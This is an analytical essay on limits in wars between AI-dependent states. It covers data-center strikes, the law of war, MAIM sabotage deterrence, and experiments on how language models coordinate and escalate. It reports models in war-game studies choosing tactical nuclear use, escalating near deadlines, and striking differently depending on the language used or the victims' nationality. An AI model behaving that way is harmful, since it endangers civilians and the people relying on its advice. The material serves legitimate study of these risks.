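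In this war, "who struck first?" has several possible answers. Iran seems to have been the first to bomb a data center, but the United States and Israel had bombed Iran the day before. The data centers Iran hit belonged to an American company and were in the UAE and Bahrain. If the Tehran strikes were a reply, the United States and Israel were responding to an attack that took place in other countries. A no-first-strike rule would have to specify whose data centers it covers (those a side owns, hosts or rents) and whether a drone that lands near one counts as a strike.

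### Room for a narrower rule

These strikes broke no established limit. Few earlier enemies had much reason to bomb a data center, so no tradition of restraint had formed like the one Schelling saw around atomic weapons. But the strikes make a general rule against attacking data centers harder to establish, because nobody can now point to an unbroken record of leaving them alone. RUSI's researchers expect others to follow Iran's example.

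Schelling's example of poison gas suggests that states can come to observe a limit even if they did not observe it at first. Armies used gas throughout the First World War, yet Germany and the Western Allies did not use it on each other in the Second. By then a treaty banned the use of gas in war, but no comparable treaty covers data centers.

The Gulf war is also an imperfect guide to a war between two AI powers. Moffet and Travers count 15 data centers in Tehran, while the United States has about 45 percent of the more than 12,000 in the world. Iran could threaten very expensive data centers with cheap drones and had few of its own to lose. An AI power that started such an exchange would risk its own war effort.

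A narrower rule might therefore still be possible, covering only the largest sites where AI powers train their models. No strike reported so far is known to have hit such a site, and Landymore describes the Gulf data centers that Iran struck as non-AI facilities. Rezaei's "also" suggests that Iran sees striking AI data centers as a further step. His threat also gives Iran a reason to leave them alone for now, because it can only threaten to destroy them while they are standing. However, he threatened to strike them in response to any new American strikes, so he was not offering to spare them during a war.

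The narrower rule is vaguely worded. "Largest" is a matter of degree, and "training site" does not mark a clear difference in kind, because the same chips can train a model one week and run thousands of copies of it the next. A could not tell from outside which B was doing. The rule would be clearer if it named the buildings, which is one reason rivals might exchange lists of protected sites before a war.

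### Buildings that everyone can see

A data center is a recognisable type of building, but an attacker can disable it without hitting the servers. Cooling units, diesel generators and gas turbines often stand in the open, and a researcher quoted by Kahn said that knocking out some chillers can take the whole site offline. If the rule covered only the server halls, B could evade it with one missile aimed at the cooling equipment. If it covered everything a data center needs, it would have to include power stations that also supply cities and weapons factories. The site's outer fence is probably the most obvious place to draw the line. B could still cut the site's power by bombing a power station 30 miles away, so A would need its own generators inside the fence.

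Both sides can easily find the largest data centers. UNIDIR's *Clouds of war* (2026) describes data centers as often the size of small cities, hard to hide and extremely costly to defend. A government that wants to spare them should usually be able to, and its opponent should soon know if there has been an explosion at one.

It may take longer to establish what caused the explosion. Amazon at first attributed the March outages to connectivity and power problems, and only later confirmed that drones had hit its buildings. In July, the attacker claimed success, which the other side denied. Satellite images can usually settle such disputes, but they may arrive too late for a government whose AI systems recommend a reply within minutes.

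The work done inside the building is much harder to see. Cloud companies do not publish who their customers are or where each customer's work runs, the RUSI researchers note, and they can move work between sites almost without interruption. A rule that protected only data centers without military work would therefore be almost impossible to police. A could claim that any data center it bombed was running B's drones, and B could not disprove this without revealing what was running there.

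Governments may also start hiding their data centers. In September, the UAE's minister for AI, Omar Al Olama, announced that his country would stop promoting the locations of its data centers (Stan 2026, *UAE minister*). Secrecy makes sense if the UAE expects more attacks, but an enemy that wants to respect a limit needs to know which buildings to avoid. It could end the limit by unknowingly bombing an unmarked data center.

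Both A and B have data centers, so the victim of a first strike could reply in kind. But A has four data centers and B has two hundred, so A would need to destroy fifty of B's to match the loss of one of its own. B might see those fifty strikes as a huge escalation, while A sees them as an exact match. This weakens the no-first-strike rule in particular, because the rule relies on the reply to punish the first strike.

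### When the law of war permits a strike

The law of war offers a rival to this limit, and governments already know it. It draws its line between civilian objects, which nobody may attack, and military objectives. As Just Security explains, a building becomes a military objective if it meets two conditions:

- By its nature, location, purpose or use, it makes an effective contribution to military action.
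- Destroying, capturing or neutralising it would bring the attacker a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time.

For a commercial data center, the first condition usually depends on what armed forces do there now or will do later. A contract between its owner and an army is not enough, because the building itself must serve the army. Storing intelligence, helping to plan operations or running military AI would all count. If a data center trained a military model before the war but has done nothing for the army since, its past work does not make it a target.

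Backup copies do not necessarily protect a building, because destroying one of five sites that hold the same military data still brings some advantage. That advantage is smaller, though, and has to be weighed against the harm to civilians. The prevailing view is that an attacker must presume a building is civilian when its use is in doubt. The attacker also has to settle the question before attacking, so Iran could not justify a strike as a way to find out what the building did.

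One data center may host a bank's systems, a hospital's records and an army's targeting software. Once the military use meets both conditions, the whole building becomes a military objective. The United States and Israel hold that if its parts cannot be attacked separately, the attacker need not count damage to the civilian servers inside when weighing civilian harm. The International Committee of the Red Cross holds that the attacker must count this damage and try to reduce it, for example by using a digital attack on the military servers alone. Under both views, the attacker must consider foreseeable harm outside the building, such as patients who die because a hospital has lost its systems, but mere inconvenience does not count as harm.

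Most of the lawyers who examined the AWS strikes thought them unlawful or legally doubtful. Moffet and Travers call them likely war crimes, and think that a physical attack on a shared data center risks being indiscriminate because a bomb cannot hit only the military servers. ICT4Peace's *Bombing Clouds* (2026) is more cautious and notes that the public record does not establish what these data centers were used for. The Intercept (2026) reports legal scholars' view that an army's use of the cloud can make the cloud a target.

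The law of war and the narrower rule protect almost opposite sets of buildings. The law protects a cloud site that serves banks and taxi apps, but it allows an attack on a huge site that trains or runs military AI if the civilian harm is not excessive. The narrower rule protects only the military AI site. A government that bombed its enemy's main AI center could therefore say, perhaps correctly, that it had attacked a lawful target, while its enemy might still see the strike as the most serious escalation of the war.

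Many of these writers want armies to keep their work out of civilian data centers, as South Korea did when it built a separate data center for defense documents and plans. Separation would protect civilians and make the legal distinction between civilian and military targets easier to follow. But it would also remove the main legal obstacle to bombing the military sites, so it would not support a limit meant to protect an AI power's most important compute.

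### The case for threatening data centers

Some strategists think governments should keep the option of striking first. *Superintelligence Strategy*, a 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, is about a state that tries to build superintelligence (AI that far exceeds people at nearly all mental tasks) and use it to dominate everyone else. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) restate the paper's central argument in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*: no superpower would stay passive while a rival turned a lead in AI into an advantage nobody could overcome. It would threaten to sabotage the rival's project, which could deter the attempt.

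The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, by analogy with the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age. The sabotage could begin with covert operations that spoil a training run, continue with open cyberattacks and end with physical attacks on data centers. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* notes that the targets could include the power supply that AI training needs. A firm promise never to strike a data center first would remove the option of physically attacking data centers to sabotage a rival's AI. On this view, a state might be more willing to gamble on a breakthrough if it knew its rival had made this promise.

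*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists the Allied sabotage of Nazi Germany's nuclear work and the American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's nuclear program as precedents for sabotage. But it argues that an arrangement that relies on sabotage would be stable only if each side could see enough of what the other was doing and had enough ability to sabotage it. Visibility is a serious difficulty because a bid for dominance, unlike a missile strike, is not obvious. The training run that produces a superintelligence might look much like the previous one from the air.

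A second criticism is that the milder forms of sabotage may stop working. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) acknowledges that Hendrycks and his coauthors treat physical attack as a last resort, but argues that better surveillance could make covert sabotage impossible and that AI projects could become very resistant to cyberattacks. A state would then have to choose between bombing its rival's data centers and doing nothing. Deterrence would depend only on the threat of ballistic attack, which the paper regards as dangerously unstable.

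Hendrycks and Khoja reply that states would be tempted to sabotage each other anyway, and that the right measures could turn this temptation into stable deterrence. The summary *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI* lists some of these measures: clearly communicated escalation ladders, transparency into data centers, and placing AI infrastructure far from population centers. Transparency would help states see what their rivals' data centers are doing. Clear escalation ladders would make a state less likely to mistake limited sabotage for the start of a general attack.

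The advice about location would reduce the number of nearby residents killed in an attack on a data center. A remote site that does only AI work is also easier to recognise as a separate kind of target, which helps any limit that covers it. But a strike on such a site is easier to justify morally and politically, and this weakens a limit by making strikes more tempting. Deterrence may benefit, because a threat to destroy an isolated building is easier to believe than a threat to bomb a city district.

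A and B could try to combine the two ideas by promising not to strike data centers unless the other side makes a bid for dominance. Each would then have to recognise such a bid in time and convince the other that it had not invented one. A, for example, would have to act before B finished training a model, because B could copy the completed model to another country within minutes. The exception would push both governments to act early and on weak evidence.

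### Fear of a breakthrough

The earlier payoff table shows how this fear can undo a limit. In that table, mutual restraint is worth 0.4 to A, and striking first against a restrained B is worth 0.3. Suppose A believes there is a chance *p* that B, if left alone, will soon train an AI that wins the war outright and leaves A with nothing, and that striking first would prevent this. Mutual restraint is then worth only 0.4(1 − *p*) to A, while striking first is still worth 0.3.

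| Chance A gives to B's breakthrough | Value to A of mutual restraint | A's gain from striking a restrained B | Confidence in B that A needs to hold back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.40 | −0.10 | 50% |
| 10% | 0.36 | −0.06 | 63% |
| 20% | 0.32 | −0.02 | 83% |
| 25% | 0.30 | 0 | 100% |
| 50% | 0.20 | +0.10 | No confidence is enough |

If A puts the chance above 25 percent, A does better by striking, even if it is certain that B would never strike first. Only A's belief matters, so this holds even if B is not close to a breakthrough. If B learns that A puts the chance at only 20 percent, B knows that a small loss of trust could lead A to attack, and may decide to strike first.

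A side that expects to lose everything to a rival's AI breakthrough within months has little reason to spare the rival's data centers for the sake of future dealings.

More transparency could help if A learned that B was further behind than A feared. If inspections lowered A's estimate from 20 to 10 percent, the confidence A needed would fall from 83 to 63 percent. But inspections could also show that B was closer than A had thought.

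The incentive to strike first also depends on how likely the strike is to work. If striking first had only a 50 percent chance of stopping the breakthrough, it would be worth 0.3(1 − 0.5*p*), and A would not strike a restrained B until *p* reached 40 percent. This is a reason to spread compute over many sites. A few missiles might end a training project in A's four data centers, but B could perhaps move its work among two hundred. So B has more to gain from striking first than A does, and A's concentrated compute makes the limit less safe for both.

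### Protecting compute or protecting people

This limit protects data centers, which the machines-versus-people limit leaves open to attack. A might see one limit as the obvious place to stop while B sees the other, and an attack allowed under one may violate the other.

| Attack | "No strikes on data centers" | "No people killed" |
|---|---|---|
| Missile destroys an empty data center | Forbidden | Permitted |
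| Drone kills two soldiers at the front | Permitted | Forbidden |
| Missile kills technicians in a data center | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Missile destroys an unstaffed drone depot | Permitted | Permitted |

Suppose A thinks the limit forbids harming people, while B thinks it forbids attacking data centers. A may destroy one of B's data centers at night, after a warning, and consider this restrained, but B will see a breach. Amazon did not say after the March strikes whether any of its employees were hurt, so it may also be unclear which line an attacker has crossed.

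The two limits also suit different powers. Suppose again that total war destroys half of each side's machines and kills half its people, and that data centers account for 80 percent of the machines' value. Each limit fully protects what it covers and leaves the rest of the war unchanged. If everything a power values is worth 100 points, the table shows how many points each limit would save.

| What the power values | Saving if both spare people | Saving if both spare data centers |
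|---|---|---|
| People 80%, machines 20% | 40 points | 8 points |
| People 1%, machines 99% | 0.5 points | 39.6 points |

If a power that mainly values people were at war with one of the other type, each would want a different limit. Sparing data centers would be easier to sustain, because even the side that gains less from that limit would lose 8 points if it collapsed, whereas the side that gains less from sparing people would lose only half a point if that limit collapsed. Keeping both limits would save the first power 48 points and the second about 40. But two enemies are less likely to arrive at a pair of rules by guessing than at a single rule, and a breach of one might end both.

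In the war between A and B, soldiers are already dying at the front, but neither side has fired at a data center. The fighting so far therefore suggests a rule against striking data centers more clearly than a rule against killing people, as long as neither government expects the other to make a breakthrough. The two rules also affect where each government might build. Only the rule about data centers protects a site in a remote desert, while the rule against killing people also gives some protection to a site in the middle of a city, where a strike could kill residents. A government that fears for its compute therefore has a reason to ignore the advice in *Superintelligence Strategy* to build data centers away from cities.

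## Whether today's language models see the same lines as people

AI systems already choose most of the targets on both sides of the war between A and B. If A's government considers data centers off limits but its targeting model applies a different limit, the model may propose a strike that ends the government's limit. All four limits therefore depend partly on which limits language models identify as obvious.

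Language models probably treat much the same things as obvious as people do, because they learn by predicting text that people wrote. People write about meeting at noon, armies that halt at rivers, and the first use of a nuclear weapon as an event unlike any other. The text also includes the work of strategists who wrote about thresholds, and probably Schelling's puzzles with their answers. Models from different companies have learned from many of the same books and websites, so they share much of this background.

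But a model learns human culture secondhand. When it tries to make the same choice as a partner, it may rely on a feature of the options that few people would notice.

### Matching answers without talking

Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026), in *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, put 28 multiple-choice questions to more than 20 models. Bardsley and colleagues had earlier asked people in Amsterdam and Nottingham the same questions, 14 in each city. They told each person to pick whatever they liked, to guess what a partner had picked, or to coordinate with a partner, where both earned points only if they chose the same option. The models answered each question 90 times, 30 in each of three random orders of the options.

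The coordination index measures agreement as the chance that two players drawn at random chose the same option. If *n* players choose among *k* options, and *m*₁ of them choose the first option, *m*₂ the second and so on, the index is

CI = [*m*₁(*m*₁ − 1) + *m*₂(*m*₂ − 1) + … + *m*ₖ(*m*ₖ − 1)] / [*n*(*n* − 1)]

Suppose ten players choose among five options, and six choose one option, three choose another and one chooses a third. The index is (30 + 6 + 0)/90, or 0.4. Multiplying this by the number of options gives a normalised index of 2. Random choice gives about 1, and complete agreement on a five-option question gives 5.

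The table shows average normalised scores for people and for two families of models, Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen.

| Questions and instruction | People | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam, pick | 1.12 | 2.02 | 1.77 |
| Amsterdam, guess | 1.27 | 1.79 | 1.82 |
| Amsterdam, coordinate | 1.85 | 2.24 | 1.92 |
| Nottingham, pick | 1.20 | 2.21 | 1.99 |
| Nottingham, guess | 1.98 | 2.01 | 2.11 |
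| Nottingham, coordinate | 2.18 | 2.50 | 2.14 |

The models' large lead under "pick" is less impressive than it looks, because repeated runs of one model share that model's leanings, while people who pick freely follow their own tastes, so their answers scatter. People are better at changing their answers when they need to match. In Nottingham, people's score rose from 1.20 under "pick" to 2.18 under "coordinate", while Llama's rose only from 2.21 to 2.50 and Qwen's from 1.99 to 2.14.

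Models also agree more within a family than across families. When Aharon and colleagues pooled Llama, Qwen and OpenAI's GPT-oss models, the mixed group did about as well as people in Amsterdam but clearly worse than people in Nottingham at guessing and coordinating. When the models came from a single family, their Nottingham scores in the paper's table were about level with people's, although the paper's text reports that people did better. A and B might therefore find a common line more easily if both had built their systems on the same freely available model, which rival states could do without cooperating.

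### Where the models looked instead

Some individual questions show what went wrong in Nottingham.

| Options | Commonest choice of people trying to match | What models tended to do |
|---|---|---|
| Friday lunchtime, Monday morning, Saturday night, Sunday night, Wednesday evening | Saturday night | Split between two answers |
| Colorado, Florida, Louisiana, Nevada, Ontario | Florida | Choose whichever came first in the list |
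| 1978, 1979, 1980, 1981, 2000 | 2000 | Often choose 1979, the only prime number |
| Win champagne, chocolate, money, nothing, a trophy | Money | Choose chocolate when told to coordinate |

On the question about prizes, people who had to coordinate scored 4.33, or an 87 percent chance of a match. The models scored 2.71, or 54 percent, and scored slightly higher when nobody asked them to coordinate.

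Aharon and colleagues also sorted the choices by the kind of cue that might explain them. People in Nottingham used several kinds, while GPT-oss-120B, the larger GPT-oss model, mostly chose options that were central in some way. The sorting is rough because another language model did it. But a preference for central options would matter in war, because the limits that Schelling thought most recognizable lie at an extreme, such as no gas or no atomic weapons. A model with this preference might take "half of the enemy's data centers" as a natural stopping place when its enemy expects "none".

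More reasoning did not help. At higher reasoning settings, GPT-oss-120B often wrote long explanations and then chose the first option anyway, on the grounds that another language model would do the same. Choosing the first option does not help two players coordinate if they see the options in different orders.

Hints in the prompt had a larger effect. When told to choose the option most different from the rest, the models almost always chose Ontario, the only one of the five places outside the United States. Their coordination score was then 2.86, almost identical to the people's 2.88, but the people had mostly chosen Florida. Models can therefore coordinate well with each other without choosing what people would choose. Suppose A's model and B's model each had to pick one type of target to spare from a list of data centers, power stations, railways, ports and satellites. Both might pick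 satellites because they are the only targets not on Earth, while both governments assumed that data centers would be spared.

A prompt about culture worked best overall. It told the model that it and its partner were both from Nottingham (or Amsterdam) and asked what people there would like. In nearly every run, the model then chose Saturday night, and average scores matched or passed the human ones in both cities. The hint did not help with the question about Florida. It could also make a model rely too much on local knowledge. With high reasoning, GPT-oss-120B often chose 1978 because the football club Nottingham Forest won the league that year.

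The culture prompt also described the model's partner as a person, whereas the standard instructions described it as another language model. Some of the original failures may therefore have been reasonable attempts to predict another language model's choices. A's model would face the same problem in the war, since it may be unclear whether a person or an AI on B's side is deciding where to stop.

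The worst results came from mixing people with models. Aharon and colleagues combined equal numbers of answers from humans and GPT-oss-120B. On the Nottingham "coordinate" questions, people alone scored about 2.18 and the mixed group scored 1.31, a fall of 0.87. In an evenly mixed group, a quarter of all pairs are two people, a quarter are two runs of the model, and half are one of each. The pairs of people score 2.18, and the pairs of runs can hardly score below 1. The mixed pairs can therefore score at most about 1.03, which is roughly what random choice would give. With the culture prompt, the fall was 0.49. In Amsterdam, the fall was 0.54 without that prompt and only 0.09 with it.

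Most of the models in this comparison date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may have instincts closer to people's. The questions are about leisure, geography and prizes rather than war. A model might recognise "no physical attacks" more easily than Nottingham's favourite evening, because so much has been written about war.

### Sharing out discs

Aharon and colleagues also tested a variant of the disc game described earlier, in which both players separately assign every disc to one player or the other. If they agree on a disc, the player it is assigned to gets its value. If they disagree, each loses a fifth of that value. The researchers set GPT-oss against choices that university students had made in an earlier study.

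GPT-oss behaved much like a player who gives each disc to whoever is nearer. When it replaced one of the two human players, the pair earned about 61 points together, compared with 51 when both were human. If it had followed the nearness rule strictly, the pair would have earned 66. Two players who both claimed every disc would have lost 42 together.

Using a larger model mostly benefited the other player. The human side averaged 19 points against the smaller GPT-oss model and 32 against the larger one, while each model earned about 28. Telling the larger model to maximise its own payoff barely changed its result.

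This is encouraging for territorial limits, since borders and rivers provide a similar cue to nearness. But the students' choices were already fixed, so nobody could take advantage of the model's moderation. Both players also lost points if they claimed the same disc, whereas in a war, a side that crosses the line may gain from it.

### Recognising a line and respecting it

A side recognises a threshold if it treats crossing the threshold as different in kind from the steps before. It respects the threshold if it declines to cross even when crossing would bring some advantage. A threshold limits a side only if the side does both, and a model can recognise a threshold without respecting it.

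In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, tested models where crossing a line did bring an advantage. Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash led two fictional nuclear powers through 21 simulated crises. Each pair of models met six times, and each model also played once against itself. Every turn, both sides announced an intention, which could be false, and then secretly chose one of 30 actions, from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's cities. The models read a description of each action but did not see how Payne had ranked it.

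In their private reasoning, all three models treated the first use of a nuclear weapon as a distinct step. Yet Payne reports tactical nuclear strikes, meaning strikes on military targets, in 95 percent of the games. The one exception was a 40-turn game in which GPT-5.2 played itself and neither copy went further than announcing that it was considering using nuclear weapons.

| Model | Games in which it reached tactical use or beyond | Games in which it reached threats against cities or beyond | Games in which it reached all-out nuclear war |
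|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Recognising the nuclear line may even have made crossing it more attractive. In one game Claude wrote that limited nuclear use "serves to demonstrate that conventional defeat will not be accepted passively". A strike could demonstrate this only if the enemy also saw it as a break from conventional fighting.

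Payne concludes that the models do have a decisive line, between tactical nuclear strikes and the destruction of cities, which is higher than where people have traditionally drawn it. Claude's behaviour fits this best, since it threatened cities in nearly two thirds of its games but never attacked them. Payne suggests that the models may have learned from Cold War writing that treated tactical nuclear weapons as usable, or may lack the fear that helps hold people back.

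Two sides that place the line differently are in danger even if each respects its own. If B's AI fires one small nuclear weapon at A's troops, it may still treat the war as limited. A's government will probably think the war is no longer limited, and may reply in a way the AI did not expect. The same could happen with data centers if a model treats the first missile strike on one as just another step and "destroy all the enemy's compute" as the real threshold, though nobody seems to have tested this.

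Part of the disagreement may come from how Payne ranked the actions. He placed a threat to destroy cities above a tactical strike, so his figures for tactical use "or beyond" can include games in which a side made such a threat without firing. Claude once chose that threat because it meant "staying below actual nuclear use". In that case Claude drew the line between threatening and firing, which is closer to where people have traditionally drawn it.

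### Deadlines and accidents

GPT-5.2's restraint depended heavily on whether the game had a known final turn. In games without a deadline, it reached tactical use or beyond in 17 percent of cases and won none of its matches against other models. When the final turn was known in advance, it reached that level every time and won 75 percent of its matches. In one game it wrote that it was behind and that there was "no future turn to recover". The earlier arithmetic about repeated decisions predicts this difference.

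The deadline games also differed in other ways, and in one scenario the instructions told both sides that whoever struck first would probably survive and that hesitation meant annihilation. Payne accepts that he cannot fully separate the effect of the deadline from the rest of the scenario. Even so, a model that keeps a limit in an open-ended exercise may not keep it in the last week of a war.

All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice by accident. Once a side was at least threatening to use nuclear weapons, each of its moves had a 5 to 15 percent chance of becoming one to three steps more severe. GPT-5.2 had chosen a final warning in one game and several tactical strikes in the other, and the simulation turned both into attacks on cities. GPT-5.2 had described the tactical strikes as limited to military targets in the disputed area, so it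 was still trying to observe a line between soldiers and civilians.

A critique on the forum LessWrong, *strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, counts 46 accidents in the 21 games, all of which escalated the conflict. It also objects that Payne's totals mix accidents with deliberate choices. An accident is not evidence of which lines a model sees, but it affects what the opponent learns, because only the side that suffered the accident knew it was one. If B's model stops at a line but a malfunction carries its missile across, it looks to A as if the model does not stop there.

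### What the simulation rewarded

In Payne's simulation, the side that took the more severe action gained territory, and a big enough lead won the game. Threats against cities counted in full only after one side had used a tactical weapon, which gave both sides a reason to use one. Nuclear strikes wore down the armed forces, but the scoring had no separate penalty for civilian deaths. A side often gained more by crossing a threshold first than by holding back, so the results mainly show what models do when keeping a limit puts them at a disadvantage.

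Recognizing the line, by contrast, was easy for the models because the actions had names such as "Limited Nuclear Use". An AI that can repeat such a label might still fail to see that a drone strike on a cooling plant breaks a rule about data centers.

The rate of nuclear use also depends on whether one counts games or actions. According to the critique on LessWrong, no model chose tactical use or anything beyond it in more than 11 percent of its actions. That is compatible with tactical use in 95 percent of games, because each game gave both sides many chances to cross the threshold. The sample is also small, at 14 games per model, and the invented states, with leaders loosely based on those of the early Cold War, may have led the models to role-play.

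Matlin (2026), in *Position*, warns that when a language model also decides what happens next in a war game, its wording can create the escalation. Payne used fixed rules to settle the outcomes, but his rules had their own bias. League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, ran a later game between AI players and conclude that nobody yet knows the source of the escalation.

### Newer models and different questions

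Newer versions have replaced all three of Payne's models. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models, including GPT-5.2, which Payne also tested, and the newer Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. In 76 crisis scenarios, each model had to advise a real nuclear-armed state to do nothing further, threaten or use conventional force, or threaten or use nuclear weapons. Each scenario lasted a single turn and offered no territory to win.

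Every model recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2 percent of its answers, and Claude never did. The models recommended nuclear threats in 8 to 22 percent, which again suggests a line between threatening and firing. The researchers found little sign that models distinguish tactical from strategic use, which is where Payne thought the decisive line lay. But they tested this only by adding a sentence that mentioned one kind of strike or the other, and the answer options did not separate the two.

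As with false alarms, a small risk in each answer can add up over a war. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average, or about 31 choices between the two sides. If each choice carried an independent 2 percent chance of nuclear use, at least one side would use nuclear weapons in 47 percent of such games.

The answers also varied from run to run. All five runs of a question agreed in only 43 percent of cases, and in 24 percent some runs recommended a nuclear option while others did not. If B's model would strike on one run in five, A might see no strike for days and draw the wrong conclusion about what would trigger one.

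*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) provides the best evidence that models inherit their lines from human culture. In its test, a model advised a nuclear power that was already winning against an enemy with no nuclear weapons. A nuclear launch would guarantee victory but was unnecessary. Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended a launch in 40 percent of the English runs and none of the Japanese runs. In a follow-up with an English prompt, the model recommended a launch in 93 percent of runs when told to reason in English and 37 percent when told to reason in Japanese.

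Touchent suggests that Japanese writing about nuclear weapons focuses more on the victims. Japanese even has single words for pianos and streetcars that survived the atomic bombings. When reasoning in Japanese, the model often mentioned moral consequences that were not in the prompt, although no model referred to Hiroshima or Nagasaki. The effect was far from universal. GPT-5.2 and several other models launched almost every time in every language, and Gemini 3.1 Pro launched less often in Japanese but more often in French. Launching also always won the game, so the test measures willingness to give up a guaranteed victory. Still, a model's line can apparently vary with the language, so A and B might get different lines from the same model if their officers work in different languages.

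Models' answers also change with the prompt's emphasis and the country they are advising. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) describes a non-nuclear crisis game about Greenland in which all eight models escalated more after a prompt that emphasised coercion. In the benchmark by Jensen and colleagues, models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 31 percent of answers when advising North Korea and 10 percent when advising the United States. Some of that gap may be sensible, since nuclear states have different doctrines.

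A line that moves with the nationality of the victims is harder to defend. Fitoussi (2026), in *I gave five AIs the nuclear button*, asked models whether to destroy a missile battery that was about to kill 1,000 of their own civilians, if the strike would kill 1,000 enemy civilians. Claude Sonnet 5.5 struck in none of 32 runs when the enemy civilians were American and in 27 of 32 when they were Chinese. When it played both sides of the same confrontation, it struck China in 10 of 12 runs as the United States and never struck the United States as China. The test was informal, and the effect did not appear in Claude Opus 5.5. But if A and B both relied on the same model with such a leaning, a rule against killing people could protect one population and leave the other exposed.

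## Whether AIs without human culture would find the same lines

Language models learn much of what they treat as obvious from human writing. Other AI systems learn with little or no human writing, for example by playing millions of games against copies of themselves. An AI system that learned strategy this way and fought on its own behalf might know nothing of Korea, poison gas or the habit of meeting at noon.

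### Goldstein's missing focal points

Goldstein argues that a war between AIs and humanity would lack most of the focal points that limit wars between people. Human armies have a reason to spare enemy civilians because they have their own to protect. But if AI systems are so general that any of them could join the fighting, there may be no AI civilians for humans to spare in return.

The same problem arises with land. An army may spare farms and homes in the hope that its enemy will do the same, but AIs may have nothing comparable to lose. Distance helps keep states at peace because they find it harder to use force far from home. It would separate the two sides less in this case, because many AIs would run in data centers inside human cities.

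Even the familiar classes of weapon might mean little to an AI. Biological weapons do nothing to software, and Goldstein suggests that nuclear weapons may threaten it no more than other weapons do. There would also be no Geneva Convention for such a war, and no record of how the two sides had behaved in an earlier one.

These gaps undermine reciprocity, because a side can reciprocate an act only if it can do something similar. Goldstein fears that where no similar act exists, the war may "move inescapably towards total war".

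He probably overstates some of the gaps. Software runs on chips, and a nuclear explosion at high altitude can damage electronics over a wide area, so an AI might be at greater risk from one than people on the ground. Most human adults could also become soldiers, yet armies still distinguish those who are fighting from those who are not. Unlike a person, though, an AI could switch from running a hospital to steering drones within seconds, and nobody outside the building would see the change.

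### Shared culture and similar circumstances

Goldstein's argument combines the problem of how enemies settle on the same line with the problem of why they keep to it. Shared culture helps them guess the same line. Similar circumstances give each side something to lose if the line fails, and something equivalent to attack if the other side crosses it. Enemies can share a culture without being in similar circumstances, and vice versa.

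Suppose D and E are two AI systems that fight on their own behalf and have learned nothing from human text. The table compares them with other possible belligerents.

| Belligerents | Shared culture | Similar circumstances |
|---|---|---|
| A and B, two states that depend on advanced AI | A good deal | Yes |
| A human government and an AI system trained on human text | Some | Few |
| D and E | Little or none | Yes, if both need data centers |
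| A human government and D | Little or none | Few |

Goldstein's worry applies most to a war between a human government and D. It applies less to a war between D and E, because each needs chips, electricity and cooling, and each could destroy the other's. Under a rule against striking data centers, the victim of a breach could reply in kind. Since D and E have little else to protect, they might value that rule even more than A and B would.

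But similar circumstances aren't enough to lead them to the same rule. D and E both need power stations, chip factories and undersea cables as well as data centers, and could agree to spare any of these. If D spares data centers and E spares power stations, each may conclude that the other is observing no limit.

### When two players rank the options differently

Aharon and colleagues formalize this problem in an appendix. They give each player a salience function, which scores each outcome the players could coordinate on by how much it stands out to that player. A focal point is an outcome with the highest score.

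If both players have the same function, they have the same focal point unless two outcomes tie for first place. If their functions differ, they may still share a focal point, but this isn't guaranteed. Suppose there are only two outcomes, *e*₁ and *e*₂. If *e*₁ stands out far more to the first player and *e*₂ stands out far more to the second, they will choose different outcomes, however clear the choice seems to each.

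Aharon and colleagues describe two exceptions based on symmetry. Suppose each player finds options equally salient if swapping them would leave the problem unchanged. These interchangeable options form groups called orbits. If exactly one option is in a group by itself, both players can pick it out even if they rank everything else differently. If several options are each alone in their group, the players can still choose the same one if they agree on which is most salient.

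Suppose two players each choose a number from 1 to 100 and win a prize if they match. One may like 1 because it comes first, and the other may like 100 because it is the largest. If neither knows which end the other counts from, one player's *n* may be the other's 101 − *n*. This reversal swaps 1 with 100, 2 with 99, and 50 with 51, so every number is paired with a different one. If the range is 1 to 99 instead, reversing it turns *n* into 100 − *n*, and only 50 stays the same. Two players who share only an understanding of this symmetry could both choose 50.

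Players with the range 1 to 100 could still beat the 1 percent chance of matching at random. If both picked at random between the two middle numbers, 50 and 51, they would match half the time. But the two end numbers, 1 and 100, are just as distinctive, so the players might choose different pairs.

The method also requires each player to look for an option that the other could single out. Symmetry does not help a player who just picks a favourite.

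The same reasoning favours zero in war. D might count E's losses in buildings, while E counts them in chips or megawatts. Ten buildings could mean almost any number of chips, but zero is the only amount of damage that is the same in every unit. Schelling's case for all-or-nothing limits therefore seems to depend less on culture than his historical examples do. However, symmetry does not settle whether D and E should choose no strikes on data centers or no strikes on power stations.

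### People from different countries

People can differ in this way even when they understand a game equally well. Jackson and Xing's experiment with coloured options, described earlier and reported in *Culture-dependent strategies in coordination games* (2014), included more than 1,000 people, mostly from India and the United States. Players in India chose the options with unequal payments significantly more often than players in the United States, who more often chose the equal option even though it paid slightly less in total.

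The Santa Fe Institute reports that the players also had different expectations of each other, and quotes Jackson as saying that this helps explain why people prefer to deal with others from similar backgrounds. For D and E, a difference in expectations would be harder to correct than a difference in taste, because a player can allow for a partner's tastes once they are known, but will make the wrong allowance after misjudging what the partner expects.

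### AI systems that meet strangers

Experiments with game-playing AIs come closer to the case of D and E. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) used Hanabi, a cooperative card game with a maximum score of 25. Players see each other's cards but not their own, and can give only a few hints. The AIs trained with a partner, then had to play with an AI from a separate training run.

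| Training method | Average score with training partner | Average score with a stranger |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
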